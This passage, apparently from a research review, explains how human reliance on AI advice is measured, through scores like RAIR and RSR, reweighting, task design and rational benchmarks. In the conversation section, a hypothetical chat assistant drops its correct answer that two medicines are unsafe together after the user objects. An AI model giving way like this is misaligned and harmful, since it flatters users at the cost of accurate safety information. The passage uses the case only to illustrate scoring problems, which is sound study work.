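Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024), in *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?*, found a different pattern in the game Connect Four. Participants proposed a move, saw the recommendation of an AI agent with a low, medium or high amount of training, and then made their move. Those with the highly trained agent improved but soon plateaued, because they followed it uncritically. Those with weaker agents relied on them too little. It made no difference whether the agent recommended moves outright or showed probabilities.

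People who follow the AI uncritically can only match its accuracy, so their performance plateaus. That may still be the best a weak player can do, so the plateau alone does not show that the participants made a mistake. It does show that, even with a strong adviser, they had not learned to play better than the adviser.

People may also misjudge an AI whose accuracy they don't know. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read game show transcripts and decided who was lying, with help from a good or a bad AI adviser. Those with the bad adviser detected fewer lies than they would have alone, unless they learned how effective it was. The good adviser helped whether or not participants knew its quality. Not knowing an AI's accuracy does little harm when always following it is the best policy, but people who always follow an AI that is worse than they are will repeat all of its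 mistakes.

### Samples with extra AI mistakes

Most experiments can't use the AI's natural error rate, because too few cases would then count towards RSR. Researchers therefore often show participants more of the AI's mistakes than they would see in practice, as Schemmer and colleagues did when they picked equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) explains that using a less accurate AI instead would introduce errors and explanations that nobody would see in a system good enough to use.

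The next table shows how this affects the scores of the user in the running example, whose RAIR and RSR stay at 0.75. The first column is an experiment in which half of the AI's recommendations are right, and the others show two levels of accuracy that the AI might have in practice.

| | Half the advice wrong | 80% accurate AI | 95% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
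| AI alone | 50.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| User with advice | 72.5% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Agreement rate | 70.0% | 83.5% | 90.3% |
| Switch rate | 40.0% | 56.6% | 69.5% |
| Complementary performance | yes | yes | no |

RAIR and RSR don't change, because RAIR counts only cases where the AI was right and RSR counts only cases where it was wrong. All the other scores change. In the first column's experiment, the user beats the AI by 22.5 points, but if the AI is 95% accurate in everyday use, the user would do worse than the AI.

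Reweighting corrects for the extra AI mistakes in the sample. Each case is weighted by the share of its kind in practice divided by the share in the sample. If the AI is 80% accurate in practice and 50% accurate in the sample, cases with right advice get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and cases with wrong advice get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The user in the example is right in 92.5% of cases with right advice and 52.5% of cases with wrong advice, so the reweighted accuracy is 0.8 × 92.5% + 0.2 × 52.5% = 84.5%. For the switch rate, the weights apply to both the switches and the disagreements, which again gives (36 + 7)/(48 + 28) = 56.6%.

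This works only if the researcher sampled randomly within the AI's right predictions and within its wrong ones. A researcher who also chose cases by difficulty needs a separate weight for each of the four combinations of whether the person and the AI are each right or wrong. Calculating those weights requires knowing how people perform alone on an ordinary sample of cases.

Reweighting also assumes that people would treat each piece of advice the same way if the AI made fewer mistakes, which is probably false. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes findings that people adjust how much they rely on an AI based on its overall performance, its confidence and their own confidence. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports an experiment in which participants noticed that an AI was making more and more mistakes and trusted it less. When the AI improved again, their trust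 did not return to its original level. Participants who see an AI fail half the time may therefore reject more of its advice than they would in practice, particularly if they receive feedback. Their RAIR would then be too low and their RSR too high, and reweighting the cases would not correct these errors.

One alternative is to keep the AI's accuracy in the sample the same as in the full data set. Participants in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) read that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of both the full set of images and the ones they saw. This let the researchers describe the AI honestly, but it gave them fewer of its mistakes to study.

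The opposite extreme is an AI with no accuracy of its own. In the experiment in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants chose which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI always recommended the one they hadn't chosen. Each participant's AI was therefore right exactly as often as the participant was wrong. Because every case is a disagreement, the design yields plenty of data, but there is no natural error rate to reweight towards. The paper acknowledges that such a design can't show whether people respond to the AI's accuracy.

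### When one of the answers is rare

So far, an error has counted the same whatever the true answer was. This makes little sense in a screening programme, where very few people have the disease and missing one of them is far worse than calling back a healthy person.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the classic example. About 1% of the women in a breast cancer screening have cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive actually have cancer, because the false alarms among the many healthy women far outnumber the cancers. People, including doctors, often guess a much higher figure, a mistake called *base rate neglect*.

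Suppose an AI with these properties advises a doctor who detects 70% of cancers alone and also clears 90% of healthy women. They examine 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, and their errors are independent. The table compares four ways for the doctor to settle disagreements.

| When they disagree, the doctor | Cancers found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
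| keeps their own answer | 70 | 990 | 0 | 1 | 89.8% |
| follows the AI | 80 | 990 | 1 | 0 | 89.9% |
| decides on "healthy" | 56 | 99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 98.6% |
| decides on "cancer" | 94 | 1,881 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 81.1% |

The third doctor has nearly perfect scores and complementary performance, but misses 44 cancers, more than the doctor or the AI would miss alone. The scores are high because over 97% of the disagreements concern healthy women, for whom "healthy" is always the right answer. The fourth doctor seems to do almost everything wrong, but finds the most cancers. This doctor finds 24 more cancers than when working alone and calls back 891 more healthy women. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed cancer and of a needless recall, which neither RAIR nor RSR measures.

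Reporting the scores separately for each true answer reveals the problem. The third doctor's RAIR and RSR are both 1 among healthy women and both 0 among women with cancer. But the scores for women with cancer come from only 38 disagreements out of 10,000 cases, so a study needs either a very large sample or extra cancer cases and another set of weights.

Schoeffer and colleagues note that accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. They propose a different solution, the *F1-score*, which engineers often use for such data. It normally combines the share of cases flagged as cancer that are cancer with the share of cancers that get flagged. Schoeffer and colleagues replace "cancer" with "right advice", so their version combines the share of accepted advice that is right with the share of right advice that the person accepts. This version no longer focuses on the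 rare answer, so the doctor who misses 44 of 100 cancers scores 99%.

von Felten and colleagues tested how an imbalance between answers affects reliance. They invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever and trained two AI models on their symptoms. One model learned from equal numbers of each disease. For the other, they removed 95% of the cold and influenza cases, so that it learned mostly from dengue patients and diagnosed dengue too often. The 46 participants, laypeople living in the UK, judged 60 patients with each model under the sequential procedure. They had read that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. On the test data, the balanced model was 81.9% accurate and the unbalanced one 73.2%, but participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each.

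| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

The difference in RAIR was very large (r = 0.85, where 1 is the maximum), and the difference in RSR was moderate (r = 0.40). With the unbalanced model, 39 of the 46 participants mostly kept their own answers. Both models were right on half the patients shown, so their overall accuracy can't explain the differences. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the one-sided advice and stopped following it even when it was right.

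If participants had merely stopped listening to the advice, though, they would have rejected right and wrong advice equally often, and the score in the last row would be about zero. But they changed a right answer after wrong advice twice as often as they accepted right advice. The mix of diseases may be part of the reason. When a model that keeps diagnosing dengue is right, it is probably mostly on patients who do have dengue, and participants had just read that Europe has hardly any dengue. Someone who took that information seriously had good reason to reject the diagnosis. Doing so lowered their RAIR in this sample, but it would nearly always have been right among ordinary European patients. Scores for each disease would help test this explanation, but the paper reports RAIR and RSR only for all diseases together.

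The unbalanced model also changed what participants answered before they saw its advice. Over the 60 patients, they initially chose dengue more often as they went on, while with the balanced model they chose it less often. von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the AI's bias reinforcing a human one. It could also be a reasonable response to a series of patients in which dengue seemed common. Either way, RAIR and RSR both depend on the initial decisions, which no longer showed what participants would have answered without the AI.

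## How the design of the task changes the scores

Asking for an initial decision can change how people treat the advice that follows. The number of possible answers, the payment and the time allowed also affect the scores, and some tasks rule out certain scores.

### Answering before or after seeing the advice

Under the concurrent procedure, a researcher can calculate the agreement rate, final accuracy, accuracy split by whether the AI was right, and the Q score of Schoeffer and colleagues. The switch rate, RAIR, RSR, the dominance measures and accuracy after disagreement all require an initial decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance on the assumption that people form their own prediction for every case and consult the AI's before deciding. If both predictions are recorded, a researcher can also calculate the highest accuracy someone could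 have reached by combining them.

Schoeffer and colleagues chose the concurrent procedure because in many real decisions nobody makes an independent judgment before seeing the AI's, and because people who have committed to an answer may hold on to it too firmly. This is an example of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to whatever answer one considered first. But the concurrent procedure also gives people an anchor, the AI's answer, because they see it first. According to *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), making people deliberate before they see advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

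Some evidence suggests that people anchor on their own answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that confident people seldom adopt a conflicting AI answer, in an analysis that held constant whether the person and the AI were right. Confident people's better accuracy therefore can't fully explain the finding. But the analysis covers only 206 disagreements from 27 people, all of whom answered before seeing the AI's answer, so it can't show that answering first made them less willing to switch.

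*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested whether it matters if people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose one of four teaching plans, and one of four reasons for it, for each of 12 classroom scenarios. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's. Half the AI's recommendations matched the panel's choices, and the other half contained a plausible mistake. One group of 72 answered before seeing each recommendation and then gave a final answer. Another group of 76 saw the recommendation first, then answered and had a chance to revise.

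| | Answered first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: right answer | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied it completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Misleading advice: another wrong answer | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Right advice: right answer | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who answered first were much better at resisting misleading advice. They did one point worse when the advice was right, but that difference was not statistically significant. Whether answering first improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI errs. Going by the percentages in the table, it helps if the AI is wrong in more than about 6% of cases. But trainees who answered first had also done somewhat better on an earlier test. Once Yan's statistical model adjusts for this, the estimated loss with right advice grows to roughly four or five points, and the break-even point rises to about a fifth of cases.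 That loss is still not statistically significant, so its true size is uncertain.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern. In one of its experiments, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. For 40 pairs, they saw the AI's answer from the start. For another 40, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. The table shows shares of all decisions.

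| | Advice from the start | Answer first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong although the AI was right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one | unknown | 0.90% |
| Had already given the AI's wrong answer | unknown | 1.92% |
| All final answers that matched a wrong AI | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Final accuracy | 92.30% | 93.17% |

Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance was significantly lower when people answered first, at 0.90% against 2.12%. But the 0.90% includes only people whom the AI misled, while the 2.12% also includes those who would have made the same mistake alone. Under the traditional measure, which counts every final answer that matches a wrong AI, over-reliance was higher among people who answered first. They acknowledge this. People who answered first were also less accurate when the AI was wrong and more accurate when it was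 right, the reverse of Yan's result.

The way participants received the advice may explain the difference. They knew that they would see the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, so when they saw nothing, they knew that the AI agreed. They had no chance to revise an answer that both they and the AI had got wrong. There is also less data on wrong advice than one would expect from the number of participants, because the AI was wrong on only three pairs in each set of 40.

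The figures for people who answered before seeing the advice imply a RAIR of 0.59 and an RSR of 0.84. Both scores require an initial decision, so they cannot be calculated for people who saw the advice from the start, and the two procedures cannot be compared directly on them.

A third arrangement lets people decide whether to see advice. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer, which they did for 26.5% of the pairs. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it than when it was shown by default, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. When people don't ask, they have no advice to follow or reject, so any match with the AI's answer is a coincidence. Including these cases in the agreement rate means it no longer measures reliance, but excluding them leaves mainly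 the cases people found hard.

### Inferring a switch that nobody saw

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, estimated how people rely on concurrent advice without asking them for an initial decision. Their participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, the same task Tejeda Lemus and colleagues used. In the concurrent experiment, 60 people alternated between 48 photographs with the AI's suggestions on the screen and 16 without.

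The unaided photographs let the researchers estimate each person's skill and each photograph's difficulty, and from these the chance θ that a particular person would get a particular photograph right alone. Their model then assumes that the person keeps any answer the AI shares, and otherwise switches to the AI's answer at a rate *s*. If the AI is right, the chance of a right final answer is

θ + (1 − θ) × *s*.

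The researchers can observe the final answers and estimate θ, so they can solve for *s*.

To see why this works, suppose the user in the running example had worked under the concurrent procedure and made the same final decisions. The researcher would see 92.5% accuracy with right advice and 52.5% with wrong advice, and would know from other cases that the user is right 70% of the time without advice. Right advice removed 22.5 of the 30 points of error, a RAIR of 0.75. With wrong advice, the user kept 52.5 of the 70 points of accuracy, an RSR of 0.75. The calculation is exact only if the unaided cases are as hard as the cases with advice and the user never drops an answer that the AI confirms.

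In the full model, *s* depends on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of three AI systems the person worked with, but not on whether the AI is right. The model therefore estimates switch rates at different levels of confidence. It can't show whether people are less likely to switch to a wrong suggestion than to a right one made with the same confidence.

To check the model, Tejeda and colleagues had 75 other people do the task under the sequential procedure, where switches are visible. In both experiments, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they had a more accurate AI. People's accuracy with the three AI systems was 57%, 62% and 68% under the concurrent procedure, and 56%, 61% and 65% under the sequential one.

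Tejeda and colleagues conclude that the procedure makes no important difference to how people rely on AI. This may be true of their task, but only 20 or 25 people used each AI system under each procedure, and the two sets of switch rates matched more in general pattern than in exact values. Participants also saw the right answer after every photograph, whereas Yan's trainees never learned whether they were right, and the order mattered a great deal for them. People who can see how often the AI is wrong may have less need to form their own answer first as protection against bad advice.

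### More than two possible answers

With more than two options, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong, and the person can also reject both answers and find the right one. The table lists some cases in a four-option task where the right answer is always A.

| Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A | switch | success | not counted |
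| B | A | C | no switch | failure | not counted |
| A | B | A | no switch | not counted | success |
| A | B | C | no switch | not counted | failure |
| B | C | B | no switch | not counted | not counted |
| B | C | C | switch | not counted | not counted |
| B | C | A | no switch | not counted | not counted |
| B | B | A | not counted | not counted | not counted |

RAIR and RSR leave out the last four rows, including the two in which the person corrects a mistake that the AI failed to correct. The labels also fit the second and fourth rows badly. Schemmer and colleagues' scheme would label the second row "incorrect self-reliance", although the person gave up their own answer, and the fourth row "incorrect AI reliance", although the person didn't adopt the AI's answer.

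Suppose the user in the running example answers 200 four-option questions and the four counts stay the same. If wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options, the 12 cases where both are wrong split into 4 with the same wrong answer and 8 with different ones. Suppose also that in those 8 cases the user switches 4 times, keeps the first answer twice and finds the right answer twice.

| | Two options | Four options |
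|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements | 76 | 84 |
| RAIR and RSR | 0.75 each | 0.75 each |
| Switch rate | 56.6% | 56.0% |
| Agreement rate | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| Wrong advice the user ends up with | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Final accuracy | 84.5% | 85.5% |

The user is slightly more accurate than before, but accuracy after disagreement falls because the disagreements now include cases where both the user and the AI were wrong. Over-reliance by the traditional definition falls by ten points, mainly because the user and the AI make the same mistake less often. RAIR and RSR stay the same, but they no longer determine final accuracy because they leave out the two answers that the user found alone.

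Yan's task had 16 combinations of plan and reason, and its results suggest that such cases are common. Among trainees who answered before seeing the advice, 10.3% of answers changed from right to wrong when the advice was misleading, and 19.5% changed from wrong to right when it was right. If no other answers had changed between right and wrong, subtracting these changes from final accuracy would put initial accuracy at 53.5 + 10.3 = 63.8% on the questions with misleading advice and 65.2 − 19.5 = 45.7% on those with right advice.

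But the trainees gave those first answers before seeing any advice, and each question came with misleading advice for about half the group and right advice for the rest. The two figures should be nearly equal, so an 18-point gap is too large to be chance. Unless the published figures contain an error, some trainees must have found the right answer after misleading advice, or abandoned a right answer that the AI had confirmed. Neither RAIR nor RSR would count these cases.

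### Feedback, payment, effort and time

Feedback helps people learn when to rely on an AI. Tejeda and colleagues calculated how accurate participants would have been with every other possible switching strategy. The average participant's strategy was better than 97%, 87% and 92% of the alternatives for the three AI systems, respectively. Tejeda and colleagues attribute this result partly to the feedback participants received.

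Feedback also changes reliance during the experiment. If a user learns that the AI is usually right and their RSR falls from 0.9 to 0.5, their average of about 0.7 describes neither stage. Researchers can report early and late cases separately, but Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance at a single point. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that few had measured what people did after the AI's performance got worse. In one that had, by Klingbeil and colleagues, trust ratings fell more than reliance.

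Payment and effort affect whether people check the advice at all, as the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest. A simple version of their reasoning is that checking is worthwhile if

chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking fixes the error × value of a right answer > cost of checking.

In the hotel-review experiment, a right answer earned 12 cents. A participant who thought the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and that checking would fix half its errors, could expect to gain 0.2 × 0.5 × 12 = 1.2 cents by checking. At $9 an hour, that pays for less than five seconds of work. A participant who therefore accepted every recommendation would have an RSR of 0 because of the payment, not the design of the interface. Raees and Papangelis note that people have more reason to check an email to their boss than an AI's judgment of whether a tweet is positive.

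Some experiments require participants to read the AI's explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features that the explanation had highlighted, to show that they had read it. This makes the data cleaner, but the scores then describe people who have read the explanation, and many users in everyday life won't read it.

How a bonus is awarded can also push people towards or away from the AI. Kokje and colleagues promised a bonus to the top 10% of performers. Always copying the AI would have given 92.5% accuracy, about the same as the average participant who had advice from the start, so it was unlikely to win the bonus. Participants who wanted the bonus therefore had a reason to override the AI now and then, even if this lowered their expected accuracy. A fixed payment per right answer doesn't reward taking that risk.

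There is less evidence on time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in computational pathology, the analysis of digital images of tissue, in which participants moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's (the average weight of advice was 0.51). They did so whether or not the AI's estimate was better than their own, and the effect seemed stronger under time stress. A higher weight of advice under time pressure need not mean worse judgment, though. People who have less time probably make worse estimates themselves, so they may be right to give the AI's more weight. Testing this would require comparing the errors of unaided estimates made with and without time pressure.

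### Conversations with a language model

The scores require one initial decision, one piece of advice and one final decision, and a conversation with a chat assistant may not clearly have any of these. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that most research on AI advice uses a single exchange, while a conversational assistant can elaborate, answer objections, compare options and restate its position. The earlier studies it cites suggest that conversation can lead to more appropriate reliance than fixed explanations do, but also to over-reliance when the AI is wrong.

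Suppose a user believes two medicines are safe to take together. A chat assistant correctly says they aren't, the user objects, the assistant changes its answer to agree, and the user concludes that the medicines are safe. If the researcher counts the assistant's first reply as the advice, the user rejected correct advice, which is under-reliance and lowers their RAIR. If the researcher counts the last reply, the user accepted wrong advice, which is over-reliance under the traditional view. In that case, neither RAIR nor RSR would count the conversation, because the user's initial belief and the advice were both wrong.

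A researcher can score the first and last replies separately, but the last reply depends partly on the user. In an ordinary experiment, the AI's recommendation on a case is the same whatever the person first answered. In a conversation, a precise question may get a better reply than a vague one, and a user who argues may change the assistant's answer. A high RAIR could then reflect skill at asking questions as much as skill at judging replies. This also affects Tejeda and colleagues' method, because the AI is no longer right on the same cases for everyone.

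Many users also ask an assistant before they have an answer of their own. Asking them to write one down first lets researchers compute RAIR and RSR, but it turns the conversation into the sequential procedure, which affects behaviour as described above. Researchers who don't want to change the conversation can still compare users' final accuracy with that of a group working without the assistant.

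Letting users check sources also makes the scores harder to interpret. A user who rejects a wrong reply after reading a reliable web page counts towards RSR, although they relied on the page rather than themselves. Accepting a right reply counts the same towards RAIR whether or not the user checked it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a record of what users opened and when.

People can also accept part of a long reply. Yan measures this with a score of 0 if neither the plan nor the reason matched the AI's, 0.5 if one did and 1 if both did. With misleading advice, the average was 0.30 for trainees who answered first and 0.49 for those who saw the advice first. This method works because each question had a fixed set of choices. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no single right answer, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures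 for it. For example, whether someone was right to follow advice on how to word a letter depends on who is judging the letter.

To keep the scores computable, Yan gave trainees fixed written advice instead of letting them converse with an AI. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, Yan revised them, and everyone assigned to the same version of the task read identical text. The results therefore show how trainees respond to fluent written advice, but not how they would have responded if they could have questioned it.

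### Who takes part, and whose mistakes they see

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants, with an average of about 309 people per study. Almost half the studies used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise, and half acknowledged such limits. In 7 studies, the researchers simulated the AI by devising output that imitated a working system.

Expertise changes which cases the scores describe. Suppose a novice who is right 55% of the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time each judge 200 two-option cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of the AI's. The novice has 72 cases that count towards RAIR and 22 that count towards RSR, while the expert has 16 and 36, respectively. The expert's 16 RAIR cases are probably the hardest, so an expert with a lower RAIR than the novice may be no worse at judging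 advice. For the same reason, lay participants' scores don't predict what professionals would do with the same system.

Researchers who simulate an AI also decide how easy its mistakes are to spot. Yan wrote each misleading recommendation in professional language around a single teaching mistake, and experts rated the recommendations' surface plausibility at 4.31 out of 5 on average. The simulated AI in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues always made the same kind of mistake, so an attentive participant could have learned to look for it. A real system's mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than those in either study. An RSR from a simulated AI therefore measures how well people resist the mistakes the researchers chose.

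## Reliance compared with a rational decision-maker

A person has reason to reject a wrong recommendation only if something in the case or the advice suggests it is wrong. RAIR and RSR don't account for this, so a person who gives up a right answer for a wrong recommendation scores lower even if the mistake was undetectable. Some researchers therefore compare people with a rational decision-maker, a hypothetical person who uses the same information as well as possible.

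### Judging with hindsight

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual standard *outcome-graded reliance* because it depends on how each case turned out. They object that it is unfair to good decisions that end badly. A patient who goes to the best doctor in the world has not relied on the wrong person just because the treatment fails. The standard can also give opposite scores to identical decisions. Suppose two loan applications are the same in every detail, and the AI predicts that neither borrower will default. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, then under this standard it was appropriate to follow the AI on the first application and inappropriate on the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

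Under their alternative, *strategy-graded reliance*, a person relies appropriately by following either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is more likely to be right given what the person knows at the time. A person who knows only the AI's track record and their own should always follow the better one, and so can never outperform it. A person who also looks at the case can do better, as when experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they know it often errs there.

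Fok and Weld also show that people can score perfectly on the usual standard and still get poor results. They imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them see when it is right. Both accept all its right answers and reject the rest, so both have a RAIR and an RSR of 1. With the AI, Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

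Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman turn the idea of grading a person's strategy into a calculation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They object that judging people by whether they follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong mixes two failures. A person may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or may judge this correctly and still make the wrong choice. Telling people the AI's accuracy might fix a wrong belief, while better incentives or a design that forces people to think might fix a wrong choice.

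They also find that the usual standard leads to contradictory diagnoses. When people with advice are more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI, they seem to have followed the advice too little. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes by type, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice. The standard also treats ignoring advice that had a 51% chance of being right the same as ignoring advice that had a 95% chance.

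### The baseline, the benchmark and the two losses

Guo and colleagues consider a decision-maker who must choose between the person's answer and the AI's in each case. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker adopts the AI's answer, which is the same as the switch rate.

The *rational baseline*, R₀, is the best expected score for someone who can't look at individual cases and must always follow the same party:

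R₀ = the higher of the person's average score alone and the AI's average score alone.

The *rational benchmark*, R, belongs to someone who knows, for every combination of information on the screen, how likely each answer is to be right:

For every case, the person's answer and the AI's answer each have an expected score, given the information shown. R is the average, over all cases, of the higher of the two scores.

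The difference R − R₀ is the most a rational user could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues call it the *value of rational complementation*.

The *mis-reliant benchmark*, Rᵐ, is the best score available to a rational decision-maker who has to switch exactly as often as the real person did. This decision-maker ranks the disagreements by how much likelier the AI is to be right, then adopts the AI's answer from the top of the list until the quota runs out. If B is the person's actual score, then

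reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

Reliance loss is how many points a person loses by switching to the AI's advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is how many they lose by switching in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure both in points because a large departure from the ideal reliance level can be harmless. For instance, if the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level gives the same score.

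### The running example with a confidence label

Suppose the AI in the running example labels each recommendation "high confidence" or "low confidence". The table shows how the labels are distributed across the 76 disagreements.

| Label | Disagreements | AI right | User right | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 48 | 44 | 4 | Follow the AI |
| Low confidence | 28 | 4 | 24 | Keep own answer |

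A rational user who has only the label to go on switches in the 48 high-confidence cases, a reliance level of 63.2%. This user is right in 44 + 24 = 68 of the disagreements and in the 112 cases where both parties were initially right, for an accuracy of 180 out of 200, or 90%. The rational baseline is the 80% accuracy from always following the AI, so the label can improve accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

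The real user switches in 43 disagreements, five fewer than the rational user. A rational user who could switch only 43 times would do so only in high-confidence cases. On average, that user would be right in 39.4 of these, in 0.4 of the five high-confidence cases where they kept their own answer, and in 24 of the low-confidence cases. Adding the 112 gives 175.8 right answers, so the mis-reliant benchmark is 87.9%. The real user is right in 84.5% of cases.

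Reliance loss is therefore (90 − 87.92)/10 = 20.8% of the possible gain, and discrimination loss is (87.92 − 84.5)/10 = 34.2%. The user achieves the remaining 45%. These are roughly the results expected from someone who switched in 39 of the 48 high-confidence cases and 4 of the 28 low-confidence ones. They should have switched in all the high-confidence cases and none of the low-confidence ones.

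Even the rational user doesn't get perfect scores, accepting 44 of the 48 pieces of correct advice (a RAIR of 0.917) and keeping 24 of 28 correct answers (an RSR of 0.857). Getting both scores to 1 would require 94% accuracy and a way to spot the four high-confidence mistakes and the four low-confidence successes, which users can't identify from the label. If a designer set a target of 1 for both scores, users would miss it however well they behaved.

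### Opposite verdicts on one user

Whether a user counts as over-reliant also depends on the benchmark. The user in the running example over-relies by Schoeffer and colleagues' definition, since the agreement rate of 83.5% is higher than the AI's accuracy of 80%. But the user switches in only 56.6% of disagreements, compared with 63.2% for the rational user, and so under-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition.

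The two definitions disagree because of the 12 cases in which the user and the AI make the same mistake. The rational user agrees with the AI in 124 + 48 = 172 cases, or 86%. By Schoeffer and colleagues' definition, this user over-relies even more than the real one, despite being right more often. Someone who handled every disagreement perfectly would also agree in 86% of cases. To agree in only 80% of cases, the AI's accuracy, and still make no errors, a user would also have to reject the AI's answer in the 12 shared mistakes, where they have no other answer to choose.

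If a designer acted on the wrong verdict and warned the user about over-reliance, the user might refuse more high-confidence advice. Each additional refusal would lower the expected number of correct answers by 0.83, because the AI is right in 44 of the 48 high-confidence disagreements and the user is right in the other 4.

Guo and colleagues' verdict also needs care because encouraging the user to switch more helps only if the extra switches fall on high-confidence cases. Each extra switch on a low-confidence case loses 0.71 right answers on average. The reliance loss of 2.1 percentage points is calculated by assuming that the user would place every switch perfectly. In the signal detection model, which holds the user's ability constant, choosing the best switch rate raises accuracy only from 84.5% to 85.1%. The user therefore can't recover most of the reliance loss without also getting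 better at choosing when to switch.

### What the two losses measure

The losses describe decisions and don't directly measure abilities, as some extreme users show. The table uses the same 200 cases and label.

| User | Reliance level | Final accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the label | 63.2% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Running example | 56.6% | 84.5% | 20.8% | 34.2% |
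| Always follows the AI | 100% | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Switches at random at the rational rate | 63.2% | 76.3% | 0% | 137% |
| Never switches | 0% | 70.0% | 200% | 0% |

Losses can exceed 100% because a person can do worse than the baseline. The user who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss only because they never choose when to follow it, and they may be unable to tell good advice from bad. A researcher who looked only at the reliance loss would advise this user to follow the AI less, but their accuracy would then drop below 80% unless they also got better at telling good advice from bad.

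Guo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that changing one of the losses will probably change the other in practice. A designer should therefore not treat the losses as separate faults that can be fixed independently. The losses are most useful for comparing groups of people who see the same cases, since the baseline and the benchmark are then nearly the same for everyone.

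### An AI that leaves little to add

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments, including one on predicting re-arrest. The oldest is from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019). Lai and Tan took 800 genuine and 800 fake hotel reviews, trained a simple model that weighs the words in a review, and asked people to tell the two kinds apart. Bansal and colleagues also reviewed this experiment, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51.1% of the time. Some groups saw only highlighted words or similar examples. Others also saw the model's answer, and one of these groups read how accurate the model was.

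Lai and Tan concluded that the more help people got from the model, the better they did and the more they trusted it. They measured trust by how often people accepted the model's answers. Among the groups that saw those answers, the one also told the model's accuracy did best, and the one given no further information did worst.

The reanalysis shows that these improvements had little to do with combining human and model judgment. People in every group were less accurate than the model alone. Even the mis-reliant benchmark was below the baseline, so people who followed the model as rarely as these participants did would have been less accurate than it even if they had chosen perfectly when to follow it. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline because people could add little to the model's accuracy. If people's and the model's mistakes were unrelated, people would be right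 on about half of the 13% of reviews that the model got wrong, which would limit the gain to 6.6 points even with perfect hindsight. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

They also found that people who read the model's accuracy and people who saw a heatmap of influential words had similar reliance losses, but the accuracy group had a smaller discrimination loss. This is surprising, because the accuracy figure is the same for every review and can't show which predictions are wrong. It may have led people to override the model only when they felt sure. The small value of complementation is another reason for caution, since both losses are divided by it. That value is 6.6 points, so a group that is right 74.6% of the time has a total loss of almost 290%, and small changes in the benchmark change that figure a lot.

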